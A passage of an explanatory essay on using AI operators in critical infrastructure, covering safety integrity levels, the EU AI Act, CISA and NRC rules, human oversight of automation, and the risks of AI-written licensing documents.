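| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 |

These levels apply to safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, not to whoever runs the plant day to day. Under IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants, an owner can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, unless it meets the stricter requirements for safety equipment. An owner who treated an AI operator as an ordinary control system would need little proof about it, but to meet the target in the example above, the protection could then fail in only one in 10,000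 cases, which is the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

For software, IEC 61508 relies more on how engineers develop a program than on measured failures. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives non-binding guidance on how AI might be used in safety functions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that one of the report's approaches is to put safety functions without AI around equipment that AI controls.

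Ringstad and colleagues describe uses that fit this division less neatly. AI could be a barrier against accidents, for example by shutting down equipment. It could also monitor the condition of other barriers, or help operators diagnose a fault when alarms flood the control room. An AI that shuts down equipment would have to meet a level in the table, with no simple backup system to lower the standard. An AI that only monitors other barriers can improve them without having to meet such a level, provided the plant does not cut its ordinary inspections because of the AI.

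### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and report serious incidents. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not forbid fully automated operation. However, people must be able to oversee the system, and where appropriate it must have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

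It is not entirely clear whether these rules cover an AI operator. The Act's formal definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover an AI that runs a power station. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. The station needs the AI to function, so its owner might argue that the rules don't apply. Chemical plants are not on the list, although other product rules may cover their equipment.

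Under the Act, suppliers of AI for infrastructure normally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. The Act sets no maximum failure rate. Ringstad and colleagues think the Act's concept of risk, which centres on threats to people's rights and social values, fits poorly with the concept engineers use to prevent major accidents. Their criticism seems fair as far as measurement goes, but the duties to keep logs and report incidents would at least produce data on disturbances, which plants now rarely publish.

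These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment, reported by The National Law Review in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the duties start in August 2028.

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 has no legal force. The agencies ask owners of infrastructure to understand how AI can fail, to consider whether they need it, to test it and assign responsibility for it, and to keep people and fail-safe mechanisms in place. They also advise strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions for physical equipment. They do not specify how many failures are acceptable, so two owners could follow the advice and still have very different levels of risk.

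American nuclear rules are stricter about requiring human operators. Only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, and one of them must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. An AI that lowered the power under supervision might be allowed, depending on how the NRC interpreted these rules, but an AI operator with no crew would need an exemption or a new rule. The framework that the NRC proposed in 2024 would allow a simpler operator's licence for some advanced reactors that can stay safe without human action, but it still assumed that the operators would be people.

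The NRC has not said what evidence would justify an exemption for AI. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said at the agency's September 2026 workshop that the NRC needs to know what a licensee's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The NRC expects to publish a new AI strategy with goals for 2027 and beyond. Most of the plans officials described concern the agency's own paperwork, such as helping inspectors find information faster.

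In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It covers the classification of AI systems by autonomy and consequences, human factors, the design of the system around the AI, management over the system's life and the safety case. The paper offers considerations and does not specify a failure probability that would satisfy all three regulators.

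A safety case can be precise about what must be proved if it begins with a definite claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and conditions, so developers must state exactly what they claim. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, "the AI is safe" would be too vague to test. A better claim would be that one named version, when its sensors are working, fails to reduce power in time in fewer than one in 1,000 intake blockages. An assessor could test that claim and see that it does not cover pipe leaks.

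### People as the last safeguard

The EU, CISA and the NRC all rely on a person to stop an AI that goes wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen want to vary the person's role with the task. AI would act alone where people are too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. During steady operation, a supervisor could interrupt it. It would need human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring power after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI copes badly with events outside its training, while people are better at interpreting an unfamiliar situation and making moral choices.

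They also concede that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis. This weakens their proposal, which gives people the most responsibility when they are under the most strain. Ringstad and colleagues go further and criticise current approaches for relying too much on people as the last barrier because they assume effective oversight is possible. The experiments on human takeover give this criticism some support, since supervisors tend to get worse at catching failures as they get used to reliable automation.

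*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a 2026 opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes an override, which lets a person switch off the AI, from a fallback, which lets the plant keep operating safely afterwards. A fallback requires people who have practised, other sources of information and procedures that do not depend on the AI. The article recommends that control rooms occasionally run with part of the AI unavailable to find out what becomes slower or impossible.

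Such exercises could help settle the dispute by measuring how often supervisors miss AI failures. If engineers secretly inserted 30 AI failures into simulator sessions and supervisors caught all 30, the rule of three would show, with about 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than one in ten under those conditions. In Wen's model, an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten. A plant should give its supervisors no credit in the safety case if they cannot pass such a test, and even if they pass, it should not claim that they catch 999 failures in 1,000. The sessions would have to include long uneventful shifts, because a supervisor who expects a failure every hour is unusually alert.

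RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes maintaining a national reserve of human skills. Governments would pay for training places, encourage experienced staff to stay, and keep a pool of workers who periodically requalify and take part in drills. The commentary cites the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when US states had to bring back retired programmers to keep unemployment systems running because few younger ones knew the old programming language COBOL. Such a reserve couldn't rescue a reactor in the first hour after a pipe leak. It would help if a regulator had to switch off the same faulty AI operator at dozens of plants, but only at plants that still had controls for people to use.

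### AI in licensing and the window for changing course

The people who review a safety case are a safeguard too, and AI has begun to affect their work. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), written for the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra criticise plans to speed up nuclear licensing with generative AI. They argue that licensing documents are valuable because they record how engineers reasoned about what could go wrong and how others challenged them. A language model can produce the documents without that reasoning, and it can make subtle errors that a hurried reviewer misses. Khlaaf and Guerra fear that the rush to power data centres will leave reviewers less time.

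Their objection is strongest where a model would write the safety analysis itself. In the Energy Department's test, AI turned an existing analysis into a 208-page application, which leaves much more of the engineers' reasoning intact. But if each page held ten factual statements and the model got one in 500 wrong, the application would still contain about four mistakes, any of which could become a latent error in the plant. The test saved weeks of work, and engineers could use that time to look for mistakes if their employer let them. Official review does not always catch such mistakes in time. Mail & Guardian reports that South Africa published a draft national AI policy, then withdrew it after finding fictitious sources in the reference list.

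In a December 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton and colleagues focus on how quickly infrastructure is coming to depend on AI, more than on any single application. They recommend introducing AI with the methods already established for risky technology, and address their proposals to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations. AI also depends on infrastructure, since it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. Pendleton and colleagues expect that as AI gradually displaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene or to reverse the change.

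Pendleton and colleagues therefore want these measures now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. In this case, urgency favours steps that keep later choices open. A utility that installs an AI operator but keeps its control room and trained crew can return to human operation if the evidence turns out to be unfavourable. The owner of a new plant built without a control room would not have that option, and would have to produce most of the proof before the first day of operation.
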